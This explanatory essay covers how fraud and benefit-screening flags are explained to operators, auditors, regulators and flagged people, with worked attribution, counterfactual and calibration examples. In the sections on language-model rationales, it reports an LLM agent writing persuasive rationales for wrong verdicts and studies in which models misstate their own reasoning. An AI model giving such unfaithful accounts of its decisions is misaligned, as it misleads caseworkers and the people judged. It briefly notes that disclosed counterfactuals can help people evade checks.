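# What operators, auditors and oversight bodies each need to know about an AI system's flags

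## Who reads a flag and what each reader has to decide

Banks, tax offices, benefit agencies and border forces handle far more cases than their staff can examine, and many use a classifier to choose which ones a person should review. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, usually by patterns found in past cases. A flag is an output that selects a case for human review. A flag alone does not prove wrongdoing, since a flagged payment may be ordinary and a flagged benefit claim may contain an honest mistake or no mistake at all. But it means that a person will read a case that would otherwise have gone unread, and several people may then need to know how the case came to be flagged.

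### From data to decision

Suppose a bank screens transfers for signs of money laundering. One customer's account normally shows a salary, rent and a phone bill. Over two days in March, four people pay in a total of €9,000, and on the third day the customer sends the whole sum abroad. The bank's records are the data. Its software uses them to compute indicators, which are features of the case that raise or lower the classifier's score. The burst of incoming payments, the speed with which the money left and the destination country raise the score, while the account's age of eleven years lowers it. The bank flags any case that scores above its threshold of 0.75. This one scores 0.83, so the transfer goes into a queue. An analyst opens it, reads the account history, asks the customer for documents and learns that four siblings have pooled money for their mother's operation. She closes the case.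 Without the documents, she might have reported a suspicion to the authorities.

Real systems work in much the same way. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020), a discussion document from the French banking and insurance supervisor ACPR, describes workshops with a few volunteer institutions, where machine-learning models produced alerts alongside the older rule-based ones. The new alerts went straight to the compliance team.

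A score of 0.83 means an 83% chance only if the classifier is well calibrated, that is, if about 83 in 100 cases with that score prove right. Some systems produce scores that are not probabilities at all. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, gives the example of a fraud detection system whose output is a distance between one person and other people, computed from that person's transaction history. Managers choose the threshold and can change it at any time. If they lower it, analysts get more cases and usually a lower hit rate, the share of flagged cases that prove correct on review. If they raise it, more laundering goes unflagged and analysts don't review it.

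Dupont and colleagues point out that re-training a classifier can change its result for the same input, and they advise firms to archive every version they have used. If a customer asks in November why the bank delayed her transfer in March, the bank needs to use the March model to explain the decision.

### Four readers and their decisions

The analyst in this story is an operator, the frontline worker who reviews a flag and decides what to do about that case. She has little time to choose whether to close the case, investigate further or report it. She needs to know where to look and how much weight to give the flag against what she can see in the file.

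An auditor is a person or team, inside or outside the institution, who tests whether the whole system works as claimed and treats people lawfully. The auditor treats the siblings' €9,000 as only one case among thousands, and asks how often the bank's flags prove right, what the classifier misses, and whether customers of one nationality end up in the queue more often than their conduct warrants.

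An oversight body is a court, regulator, parliamentary committee or similar body that can permit, limit or stop the system's use. Its members have to decide whether the bank or agency may keep using the system, and on what conditions. They often cannot examine a model themselves, so they base the decision on what auditors and the institution give them.

The flagged person has to decide whether to contest the flag, if she knows about it. The ICO considers reasons vital to this decision because they let people judge whether the reasoning was flawed and build a coherent argument against it, while knowing the input data lets them point out errors or gaps. The bank's customer can produce her siblings' messages if she is told that four payments in two days set off the flag, but if the bank mentions only "unusual activity", she can object only in general terms.

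### Local and global explanations

A local explanation describes why the system flagged one case. It is often an attribution, which divides the score among the indicators that produced it, or a counterfactual, which states what would have to differ for the case not to be flagged. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all cases. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) divides global explanations into how a system works and how well it works, with the second category including its performance, its risks and when it should not be used.

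*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) recommends global methods for developers and for "validators" such as auditors, who care about general behaviour, and local methods for operators and affected people, who care about the case in hand. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it is too simple for the decisions each reader has to make.

A local explanation shows the analyst that the burst of payments contributed most to the score. To decide whether that should worry her, she also needs to know how such flags usually turn out across all cases. If nineteen of the last twenty came from families or flatmates pooling money, a phone call is more appropriate than an investigation. The auditor, by contrast, needs to see individual cases as well as a global summary. The summary may accurately rank account age as a minor indicator even though it decides nearly every flag for students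 who have just arrived from abroad, and an auditor who never opens individual cases could easily miss this. The customer can rebut a local reason, but she cannot tell from it whether the bank flags people like her more than others, so she needs figures from outside her own case to support a complaint of discrimination. A court may have to rule on one person's complaint and on the lawfulness of the whole system in the same judgment.

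Some evidence suggests that people who work with these systems want the global account more than researchers have assumed. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. Most of the interviewees' comments were about how a system works, and few were about why it had made a particular decision. They wanted to know what data the system had learned from and how it fails. When the explanations they were given fell short, they went to the developers or changed the inputs to see what happened. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. The group was small, all of them had postgraduate degrees, and the researchers found them through professional contacts. The four who called themselves end-users had some other main job at the time, so a caseworker who has to clear many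 flags by a deadline may want something else.

Readers also need some information that is neither local nor global in this sense. The ICO separates outcome-based explanations, which concern the result in a particular case, from process-based ones, which concern how an institution governs the design and use of its system. A process-based explanation can include who chose the threshold and whom the customer can ask for a human review. No analysis of the model would reveal these facts, and an oversight body or a flagged person may need them more than any list of indicators.

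### Schemes that sort explanations by audience

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that it is a mistake to ask whether a system is interpretable without asking to whom. They distinguished six roles:

- Creators own or build the system.
- Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs.
- Executors make decisions that its outputs inform.
- Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect.
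- Data-subjects are the people whose personal data went into training.
- Examiners audit or investigate the system.

One person can hold several roles. In their bail example, the judge may be both operator and executor. In their loan example, the employee who deals with the applicant is only an operator, because senior staff have already set the rule that turns the system's output into a decision. An analyst who must escalate every score above 0.9 makes no decision either, so an explanation of the flag cannot change what she does.

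Tomsett and colleagues also asked what each role needs. Executors who do not operate the system need explanations of its outputs and have little use for its internals. Data-subjects never see an output, so only information about the system's workings and training data helps them. Examiners need both kinds of information. When they investigate an old decision, they also need an explanation identical to the one the system gave at the time, so the institution must either store explanations or keep the means to reproduce them.

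The French scheme grades the depth of the explanation instead. Dupont and colleagues define four levels:

- Observation (level 1) covers what the algorithm is for and how its outputs vary with its inputs.
- Justification (level 2) covers why it produces a result, in general or in one case, in simplified form.
- Approximation (level 3) covers how it works, as far as explanatory methods and a study of the model's structure can show.
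- Replication (level 4) amounts to proof that it works correctly, and in practice requires a line-by-line review of the code, a full analysis of the datasets and an examination of the model's parameters.

A level describes an explanation, not a model. A decision tree is simple enough that anyone can print every branch, but a firm can still give a level-1 explanation of it by stating that it is a decision tree and listing its inputs. Dupont and colleagues consider this enough where the detailed behaviour need not, or must not, be disclosed. They admit that a single scale over-simplifies. *Identifying the ‘right’ level of explainability*, a later set of slides by Maxwell and Bertrand from Télécom Paris, puts the six roles and the four levels on one chart, so the two schemes can at least be used together.

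Surprisingly, the French supervisor suggests giving the shallowest explanation of an asset-freezing alert to the person who decides the case. The analyst who reviews the alert gets level 1, internal control gets level 2 and the auditor gets level 3. The supervisor reasons that the algorithm creates no new risk at the analyst's stage as long as she handles alerts exactly as she did before, which is a big condition. The same document also warns that people may feel more personally responsible when they contradict an algorithm than when they confirm it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the algorithm does not affect their judgement. The supervisor lists no level for the customer whose assets are at stake. More power does not bring a deeper explanation in other uses either. For a model that computes a bank's solvency margins, the technical team that validates it gets level 4, and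 the governing bodies that approve it get level 2.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard from the engineers' association IEEE. The standard has a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five stakeholder groups (end users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses). Each level is defined by a property that an assessor can find present or absent. In the version for robots, the scale for end users starts with a manual and rises to a function that answers "what would you do if …?" The scale for investigators starts with a recording device and, at level 4, requires a log that includes the reasons for the robot's high-level decisions. A high score for one group doesn't imply a high score for any other, and a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group.

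A system that flags people fits this draft standard awkwardly. Winfield and colleagues list operators among those who apply the standard rather than those who benefit from it, but their worked example of a hospital cleaning robot counts the robot's operators as users. A fraud analyst would presumably be a user too. The flagged person is closest to the general public, and the levels for that group cover being told that a machine is at work and what data it collects. The right to ask "why?" is on the scale for end users instead.

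Roughly, then, the three schemes place the four readers like this:

| Reader | Tomsett and colleagues | Dupont and colleagues | Winfield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Operator, executor or both | Level 1 (asset-freezing alerts) | End user |
| Auditor | Examiner | Level 2 for internal control, level 3 for auditors (asset-freezing alerts) | Safety certifier or accident investigator |
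| Oversight body | Examiner | Level 2 for governing bodies (solvency models) | Safety certifier; lawyers and expert witnesses in court |
| Flagged person | Decision-subject | No entry for asset freezing; level 1 or 2 for insurance customers | General public, at best |

All three schemes reject a single explanation for everybody, and all three give the people who check a system some access to its workings. They disagree about the flagged person, who has a role of her own in one scheme and barely figures in another. Even papers with an author in common can divide people up differently. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues), whose writers include the lead author of the six roles, puts an insurer's staff, its director and its clients into one community of "users". *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) surveys such lists and concludes that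 there is no absolute truth about the number or types of stakeholder. The newest international document, a technical specification from ISO/IEC (2025), groups stakeholders' objectives under ten headings. Users, auditors, subjects and authorities each have their own heading, which comes close to dividing people by the decision each has to make.

Winikoff and colleagues do not sort by stakeholder because they see no clear distinction between the groups. They rely on interviews by Hoffman and colleagues, in which all but two participants had experience of more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same things explained in the same way. *Beyond expertise and roles* (2021) had already dropped roles and described people's knowledge separately from their needs.

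The objection is right that one person can fill more than one role. A benefits officer may review flags four days a week and check a sample of her colleagues' closed files on the fifth. On the fifth day she is judging the system, so she needs an auditor's evidence, whatever her job title. Sorting readers by decision therefore answers the objection much better than sorting them by job. Winikoff and colleagues in effect accept this when they tell assessors to identify the stakeholders and their goals before filling in the scoresheet. Nobody can judge whether an explanation is adequate without knowing those goals.

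### Two tensions

Giving each reader as much explanation as the decision can use carries a risk, because an explanation can mislead. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model, and they warn of automation bias, the tendency to place unwarranted trust in automated systems. According to Preece and colleagues, even a plausible explanation may simply confirm what the reader already suspected unless counterfactual cases come with it, and too much detail may overwhelm the reader. The danger grows when an explanation lacks faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what the model relied on. Winikoff and colleagues consider an explanation with invented reasons worse than none. For example, an analyst who reads "unusual destination" may spend an hour investigating the destination when the score came from something else.

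Disclosure can also help an adversary. The ICO says that a person who accepts the reasons for a decision can properly use the explanation to change their behaviour and try to get a better result next time. But a launderer who learns that four payments in two days set off a flag can spread them over a month. This is gaming, which means changing one's data or behaviour in a way that avoids the flag but doesn't change the underlying fact the bank wants to detect. Tomsett and colleagues mention a lender's worry that applicants could do the same with a credit model, and Winfield and colleagues observe that a lack of transparency is often the first line of defence in security. Neither group measured how much an applicant or a launderer would gain from knowing the indicators.

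## How the reasons attached to a flag are produced

Several techniques can produce the reason an analyst sees, such as "unusual destination." It may name a rule that fired or a large term in a formula. It may also come from a separate program that examined the classifier after it scored the case, or from a language model that wrote a paragraph about the file. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) points out that these techniques draw on different evidence and answer different questions. A reader who does not know which technique produced a reason can easily misread it.

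### Fixed rules and red flags

With a fixed rule, an institution writes down a condition and code checks it against the records. The reason for a flag is the condition together with the number that met it, so no separate procedure is needed to produce it. *JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds eight such red flags for money laundering from the guidance of FINTRAC, Canada's financial intelligence agency. One flags customers who make two or more cash deposits of between 9,000 and 10,000 dollars, because banks must report deposits of 10,000 dollars or more and some people split their cash to stay below that amount. Another flags customers who receive e-mail transfers from at least nine different people.

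A reason of this kind is always faithful, because the code did compare the number of senders with nine. It can still be a poor reason. FINTRAC gives no number of senders, so Yang and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile among customers who use such transfers. When they set thresholds of this type from random samples of 1,000 customers instead of all 38,712 in their development data, a typical sample changed the red flags of 274 of the 4,000 test customers. FINTRAC is also concerned with unrelated senders, but the data do not show who is related to whom, so nine cousins contributing to a wedding would trigger the flag just as nine strangers would.

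Rules also apply the same way to every customer. In the same data, a teacher received one small wire from abroad, and an unemployed customer sent out five times more money than came in. Both triggered the red flag for international wires, and a program that only counts red flags would rate them the same.

### Coefficients of a logistic model

A logistic model replaces yes-or-no rules with weights. A benefit agency supplies past claims that its staff have checked. Training on these claims produces a weight (or coefficient) for each indicator and a starting value called the intercept. To score a new claim, the model adds the intercept to the weights of the indicators that are present. The total is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the score expressed as a probability.

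In this invented example, an agency's model has an intercept of −3.0 and three yes/no indicators: a new bank account, an address shared with other claims, and an income declared as a round number. A claim with none of them scores 4.7%. A claim with all three has log-odds of −3.0 + 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 0.1, a score of 52.5%. The agency's threshold is 50%, so it flags the claim.

| Indicator | Weight | Share of all claims | Contribution to this claim's log-odds | Score without it |
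|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bank account | +1.2 | 10% | 1.08 | 25.0% |
| Address shared with other claims | +1.5 | 5% | 1.425 | 19.8% |
| Income declared as a round number | +0.4 | 30% | 0.28 | 42.6% |

The intercept and weights are a complete global explanation, because anyone who has them can recompute every score. A weight of 1.5 means that a shared address multiplies the odds by about 4.5, whatever else is in the claim. But the effect on the score depends on the other indicators. A round number raises the score of a claim with no other indicators from 4.7% to 6.9%, and that of a claim with the other two from 42.6% to 52.5%. Weights also don't show how common an indicator is. If nearly every claim had a certain indicator, it could have a large weight without helping to distinguish most claims from one another.

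Weights become unreliable when indicators overlap. If most people at shared addresses also have new bank accounts, the training data contain few claims with only one of the two indicators. A slightly different sample of past claims could then shift much of the weight from one indicator to the other.

### Shapley attributions

A Shapley attribution explains why this claim scores higher than the average claim. The calculation takes the model, the claim and a set of background claims for comparison, and returns one number for each indicator. The numbers add up exactly to the gap between this claim and the average. The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players:

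$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the set of all n indicators, S is any group of them without indicator i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the indicators in S are known. The square bracket is the rise in the expected score when indicator i is also known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the group S comes before i. The attribution φ is therefore the average rise over every order in which the indicators could become known.

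The invented model only adds on the log-odds scale, so the order in which the indicators are added makes no difference. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that if the indicators are also independent of one another, each contribution depends only on how far the claim's value is from the average. The average log-odds over all claims is −3.0 + 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 1.5 + 0.30 × 0.4 = −2.685. The shared address contributes 1.5 × (1 − 0.05) = 1.425, the new bank account 1.2 × (1 − 0.10) = 1.08, and the round number 0.4 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.28. Together they raise the log-odds from −2.685 to 0.1. The agency's screen would show the shared address as the main reason, and an investigator could then look up the other claims from that address.

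The number of possible groups doubles with each added indicator, from eight for three indicators to more than a billion for thirty. Calculating Shapley attributions exactly is intractable in general, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). SHAP, the usual software for these attributions, has a fast exact version for models made of decision trees, which *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) describes as close to a default choice for fraud models of that type. For other models, SHAP samples groups at random. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) warns that two runs with different random seeds can therefore produce different lists of important features for the same loan applicant.

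### Where attributions break

The choice of baseline, meaning the claims used for comparison, can change the main reason. Suppose the claimant in the invented example lives in a hostel and the agency compares her only with other hostel residents, 80% of whom share an address with another claim. The shared address now contributes 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30, and the new bank account becomes the main reason with 1.08, although the model, the claim and the score are unchanged. Both attributions are correct, but the first explains why she stands out among all claimants and the second why she stands out among hostel residents. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys 105 works, concludes that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and provides a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

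Another choice is how to fill in the indicators treated as unknown when computing v(S). The interventional method draws their values at random from background claims, while the conditional method draws them only from claims that match the known indicators. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the indicators are independent.

Suppose the agency also records whether the phone number appears on other claims, that this happens exactly when the address is shared, and that the model gives the phone number a weight of zero. The interventional method gives the phone number no credit. The conditional method splits the 1.425 equally between the phone number and the address, about 0.71 each, because the two indicators always match. The new bank account then becomes the main reason, and the phone number ties with the address for second place even though it has no effect on the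 model's score.

*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) shows the same problem in malware detectors. When several groups of features reflect one underlying property, the conditional method takes some of the credit from the feature the detector used and gives it to features the detector never uses. The interventional method avoids this, so it is better for finding out what a model relied on, but it scores combinations of features that could never occur together. In credit scoring, *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that SHAP sometimes gives one of two highly correlated features a positive value and the other a negative one.

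Correlated indicators can make the reasons for a flag unreliable even when they are calculated correctly, because the model could easily have turned out differently. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) traces this problem in boosted trees, a common type of fraud model made up of many small decision trees. The training software builds the trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by earlier trees. If the first tree happens to use one of two nearly identical indicators, it leaves less for the other to contribute. Training with a different random seed can reverse the two indicators' positions in the importance ranking while barely affecting the accuracy of the predictions.

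In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete all at once. For example, two equally good credit models can rank income and debt-to-income ratio in opposite orders. If the lender replaces one model with the other, a faithful ranking must change, so a ranking that stays the same must misdescribe at least one of them. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked.

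Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. This suits an auditor who wants to know which indicators matter in general, but it is less useful to a flagged person, because only one model flagged her and the average may hide what that model did.

Different attribution methods also disagree about the same model. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). They think the question of which method is correct is usually ill-defined, since each method rests on its own assumptions. That position is reasonable mathematically, but it lets an institution pick the method whose reasons look best.

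### Counterfactuals

Even a perfect attribution explains only the score. A counterfactual explains the flag by identifying changes to the case that would have removed it. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) require that a counterfactual contain no unnecessary changes. In their example, a system flags a card payment made at a casino abroad. If the system would have allowed the same payment at a domestic casino, the foreign location is one explanation. If it would also have allowed the payment abroad at a business other than a casino, the casino is another. To find such explanations, a program takes the case, the model and the threshold, tries changes to the case, and returns the smallest change that removes the flag.

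In the invented claim, removing any one of the three indicators is enough to clear the flag, so "smallest" needs a measure of size. Measured in log-odds, the smallest change is removing the round number, which lowers the score from 52.5% to 42.6%. The same flag therefore has the shared address as its main reason and the round number as its smallest counterfactual. An investigator learns almost nothing from the round number, since 30% of all claims have one. But someone who wants to evade the check learns that they can declare an income of €1,483 instead of €1,500, without changing the address, the bank account or any fraud.

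Changing the threshold can change the counterfactuals but not the attributions. If the agency lowered its threshold to 20%, a less round income would no longer remove the flag, and neither would an older bank account, which leaves the score at 25.0%. The claim would avoid the flag only without the shared address (a score of 19.8%) or without both of the other indicators (18.2%). The contributions would still be 1.425, 1.08 and 0.28. This illustrates a central point of Fernández-Loría and colleagues, that a feature can have a large importance weight without affecting the decision. Here the new bank account contributes 1.08, but changing it alone would not remove the flag.

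A decision usually has several counterfactuals, and the institution chooses which to show. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a woman she needs a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, but doesn't tell her that the system would have approved her if she were a man. An honest counterfactual has drawbacks too. "If your income were higher than 3,000 dollars" reveals the lender's threshold, and many such answers may let an outsider rebuild the model.

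Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2024), in *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design*, add that counterfactuals cannot explain how a system reached its result and do not necessarily help someone challenge a refused loan. Similarly, the claimant with the round income learns that a different figure would have spared her the review, but not that her address counted most against her.

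### Similar past cases

An explanation can also consist of examples. A program represents each case as a list of numbers, puts the numbers on a common scale, and retrieves the past cases closest to the new one, along with what reviewers found. People often reason this way, and an analyst may learn more from three closed cases than from a list of weights.

Similar past cases can be a misleading explanation for a flag, because the classifier may never have compared them with the new case. A model made of decision trees adds up the outputs of its trees, while a separate calculation with its own measure of distance finds the similar cases. That calculation may give the same weight to an indicator that decides most flags as to one that decides none, so a past case can be very close to the new one and still have a very different score.

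In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) shows how an agent's reasoning can mislead. He attached an investigating agent, a language model with access to a few tools, to a tree-based fraud classifier and tested it on synthetic mobile payments. The agent could retrieve the payment details, the classifier's score with its five largest SHAP attributions, facts about the accounts involved, and the distances to the nearest known fraudulent and legitimate payments. In one fraudulent payment, a customer withdrew 411,566.70 in the simulated currency to an account that had received transfers from nine different senders. The classifier's score was 0.677, and its two largest attributions pointed towards fraud. The agent wrongly concluded that the payment was legitimate because it was closer to the nearest legitimate example (a distance of 0.014) than to the nearest fraudulent one (0.072).

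### Reasons written by a language model

The agent in that case also wrote a clear rationale, in which it called the classifier's score the strongest evidence and then went against it. Sharma tested 60 payments with middling scores, half of them fraudulent. The agent was right about 39, while simply applying a threshold of 0.5 to the classifier's score gave the right answer for 43. The two methods disagreed on eight payments, and the agent was wrong about six of those. The sample is too small to prove that such an agent makes decisions worse, and the language model, Llama 3.3, dates from 2024. But the agent also wrote coherent rationales for its wrong verdicts, so a well-written rationale was not evidence that the verdict was right.

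In other systems, the language model judges the case and then explains its judgement. No formula links the explanation to the judgement, and the explanation may only be what a sensible person would say about such a case. To test whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its judgement, one can either examine the model's internal features or change the case and see whether the judgement changes as the explanation implies.

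AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, asked four small open models whether each feature in three financial tasks had a positive, negative or neutral effect. They compared the answers with Shapley values for the models' own predictions. Calculating these values took about 440 model calls per loan. When the models also had to give a rationale, the stated direction matched the calculated one for between 29% and 57% of features on average, depending on the model, compared with 33% for guessing. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models relied on the everyday meaning of feature names such as "cash" and "liabilities". The test was harsh because the models had to describe each feature's effect in general, without being given a particular case.

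Language models are also poor at identifying what changes to the input would have reversed their own predictions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models simple prediction tasks, such as whether a person of a certain age and education earns more than 50,000 dollars. The datasets held every possible combination of features, so the researchers knew exactly where each model's answer changed. When asked what would have reversed their prediction, the models usually gave a change that worked but was far larger than necessary. For example, to change a house's predicted price from cheap to expensive, OpenAI's o3 often proposed the biggest house in the dataset. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models mostly gave one that was too small, and on the income task the share of answers that worked fell from 97% to 36%.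 A claimant who followed such advice could easily be flagged again.

More recent evidence is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on medical, business and ethical decisions. Five other models tried to predict how the tested model would decide a slightly different case, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model has some knowledge of itself that outsiders lack.

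The two results are compatible, since a model can convey roughly which factors affect its answer without identifying exactly where that answer would change. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and for the larger models the figure was still about 6% to 8%. An analyst reading a single rationale cannot tell whether it is misleading in this way.

Making a rationale look more reasonable can make it less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to edit a short text so that their own classification of it would change. The share of edits that worked rose with model size, by 12 percentage points per doubling. When the models first had to name the key evidence, they more often edited words that human annotators had marked as relevant, but their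 edits changed the classification less often. An institution that tunes its prompts until caseworkers like the reasons may likewise be making those reasons less faithful.

Some written reasons are simpler to check because they claim that something is missing. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between short profiles and say what a rejected profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints named a fact that the profile did contain. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again. In one run with three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length (an odds ratio of 3.57), but the effect did not clearly reappear with other models or with more profiles to choose from. Checking whether the fact is missing is easy enough for everyday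 use. If a reason mentions "no proof of address", a program or a caseworker can look for one in the file before anyone writes to the claimant.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations for an identical input, and that asking for an explanation may itself influence the decision. An agency therefore has to store the original explanation, because it cannot count on reproducing it after a complaint.

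### JevRisk: code for the facts, a language model for the judgement

JevRisk, the system whose eight red flags served as examples of fixed rules, combines those rules with a language model. The rules give exact facts but ignore the customer's circumstances, and the language model can consider circumstances but is less reliable when it has to add up long records. Yang and colleagues therefore divide the work:

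1. Code computes the red flags and writes a case file. The file holds the customer's occupation, age and similar details, a short summary of cash deposits, transfers and wires, and all eight red flags, each with a definition, a status of "present" or "absent", and the number behind it.
2. Jev, a language model that answers yes/no questions with a probability, reads the file and answers two questions. One is whether the customer's occupation, in itself, makes the customer a high money-laundering risk. The other is whether this customer is a high risk.
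3. The system multiplies the two probabilities to get the score.

The teacher with one small wire gets a score of 0.002 and the unemployed customer 0.041, although both have the same red flag. On synthetic data from the Canadian bank Scotiabank, JevRisk ranked a high-risk customer above a low-risk one in 92.3% of random pairs, compared with 83.0% for a simple count of the red flags. JevRisk needed no labelled cases, and the conventional models did better only when they had several thousand. On real loans from two lenders, its results were much lower, 62.8% and 65.1%, but still above the count. The money-laundering labels are the bank's own risk ratings, so the 92.3% figure measures agreement with the bank's judgement, not success at catching launderers.

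An auditor can trace each red flag to a guideline or a stated choice and recompute it, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Jev's own judgement remains unexplained. This gap is bigger than it may appear, because the red flags contribute fairly little to the result. When the researchers removed them from the case file, along with the facts computed only for them, the 92.3% fell only to 91.1%. The answer about occupation reached 84.0% by itself, slightly more than the count of all eight red flags. An analyst who sees a high score next to "international wires: present" will naturally assume the wires are the reason, when the customer's job may have mattered more. Showing her both probabilities would reveal that, but not why Jev considers the job risky. The case file leaves out gender, but the researchers did not test for bias across protected groups.

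A bank could also apply the older methods to Jev. An exact Shapley attribution requires scoring a customer under all 256 combinations of the eight red flags, which would cost about one cent, since rating all 195,789 customers in the data costs about 9 dollars. But as with interventional attributions elsewhere, some combinations produce impossible files, such as one that lists wires to three foreign countries but marks "international wires" as absent. Jev's rating of such a file may reveal little about how it rated the real one.

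## What a confidence figure means to each reader

A caseworker who sees "90%" beside a flag could read it as a raw score, a calibrated probability that this particular claim is wrong, the share of all flags that are correct, or the share of all wrong claims that the classifier flags (recall). These four numbers can differ widely in the same system, especially when wrong claims are rare.

### Why a good classifier can produce mostly false flags

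Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1% are wrong. Its classifier flags 90% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The hit rate is 900 out of 5,850 flags, or 15.4%. More than five in six flags fall on people whose claims are correct. Correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so flagging even a small share of them produces many false flags. The classifier is still useful because a flagged claim is about 15 times as likely to be wrong as a claim picked at random. But a manager who hears that it "catches 90%" would be badly mistaken to conclude that 90% of flagged people have done something wrong.

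The hit rate depends on the claims as well as the classifier. If 10% of claims were wrong, the same classifier would produce 13,500 flags, of which 9,000 (66.7%) would be right. A hit rate from one region or year may therefore not hold in another.

### From a score to a probability

Because wrong claims are rare, developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of wrong and correct claims, so that it has enough wrong ones to learn from. The scores then come out as if half of all claims were wrong. A simple formula corrects this:

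$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\tau/(1-\tau)}$$

Suppose wrong claims make up half of a model's training data (τ = 0.5) but only 1% of all claims (π = 0.01). The model gives a claim a score s of 52.5%, the same score that a different model gave earlier to the claim with three indicators. The odds are 0.525/0.475, or about 1.105. The training odds are 1 and the true odds are 1/99, so the corrected odds are 1.105/99 and the corrected probability p that the claim is wrong is about 1.1%.

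| Score | Probability that the claim is wrong if 1% of all claims are |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 95% | 16.1% |
| 99% | 50.0% |

A score of 50% means only that the claim resembles wrong claims and correct claims equally well, so the chance that it is wrong stays at 1%. If the agency sets its threshold at 50%, a claim just above it has about a one-in-90 chance of being wrong. Flags overall are right 15.4% of the time, but that average includes the strongest flags and is about 14 times too high for a claim just above the threshold.

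The correction works only if the scores fit the training data and if the wrong and correct claims in that data are typical of wrong and correct claims in general. An agency that trains on old files its staff found suspicious fails to meet the second condition.

Only 0.129% of the simulated payments Sharma used were fraudulent, but half of those in his test of the investigating agent were. So the share of correct verdicts in that test is not the hit rate an analyst would see at work.

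An agency can also check calibration directly by sorting fully checked cases into groups by score and plotting each group's average score against the share of its cases that proved wrong. On this calibration curve, a well-calibrated system's points lie close to the diagonal. Good calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. A program that gives every claim a probability of 1% would be perfectly calibrated in this example, but it could not help anyone choose which claims to review.

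### Why the outcomes of flagged cases are not enough

Most agencies know the outcomes only for the cases they flagged. In the example, staff could review all 5,850 flags and find the 900 wrong claims without learning whether the classifier missed 100 others or 1,000. The hit rate would be 15.4% either way, but the classifier would have caught 90% of wrong claims in the first case and 47% in the second. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees.

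Outcomes also arrive late, when the fraud may already have changed. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, notes that fraud teams often learn outcomes through investigations, disputes, chargebacks or the police.

Finally, a flag can influence the reviewer who is supposed to check it. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) describes an experiment in which people labelled news articles, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. When the suggestion fully diverged from the reference label, the share of people's labels matching the reference fell from 26% to 18%. Across the experiment, people's confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale. If a caseworker accepts a false flag in this way, the agency records it as a success and its hit rate rises.

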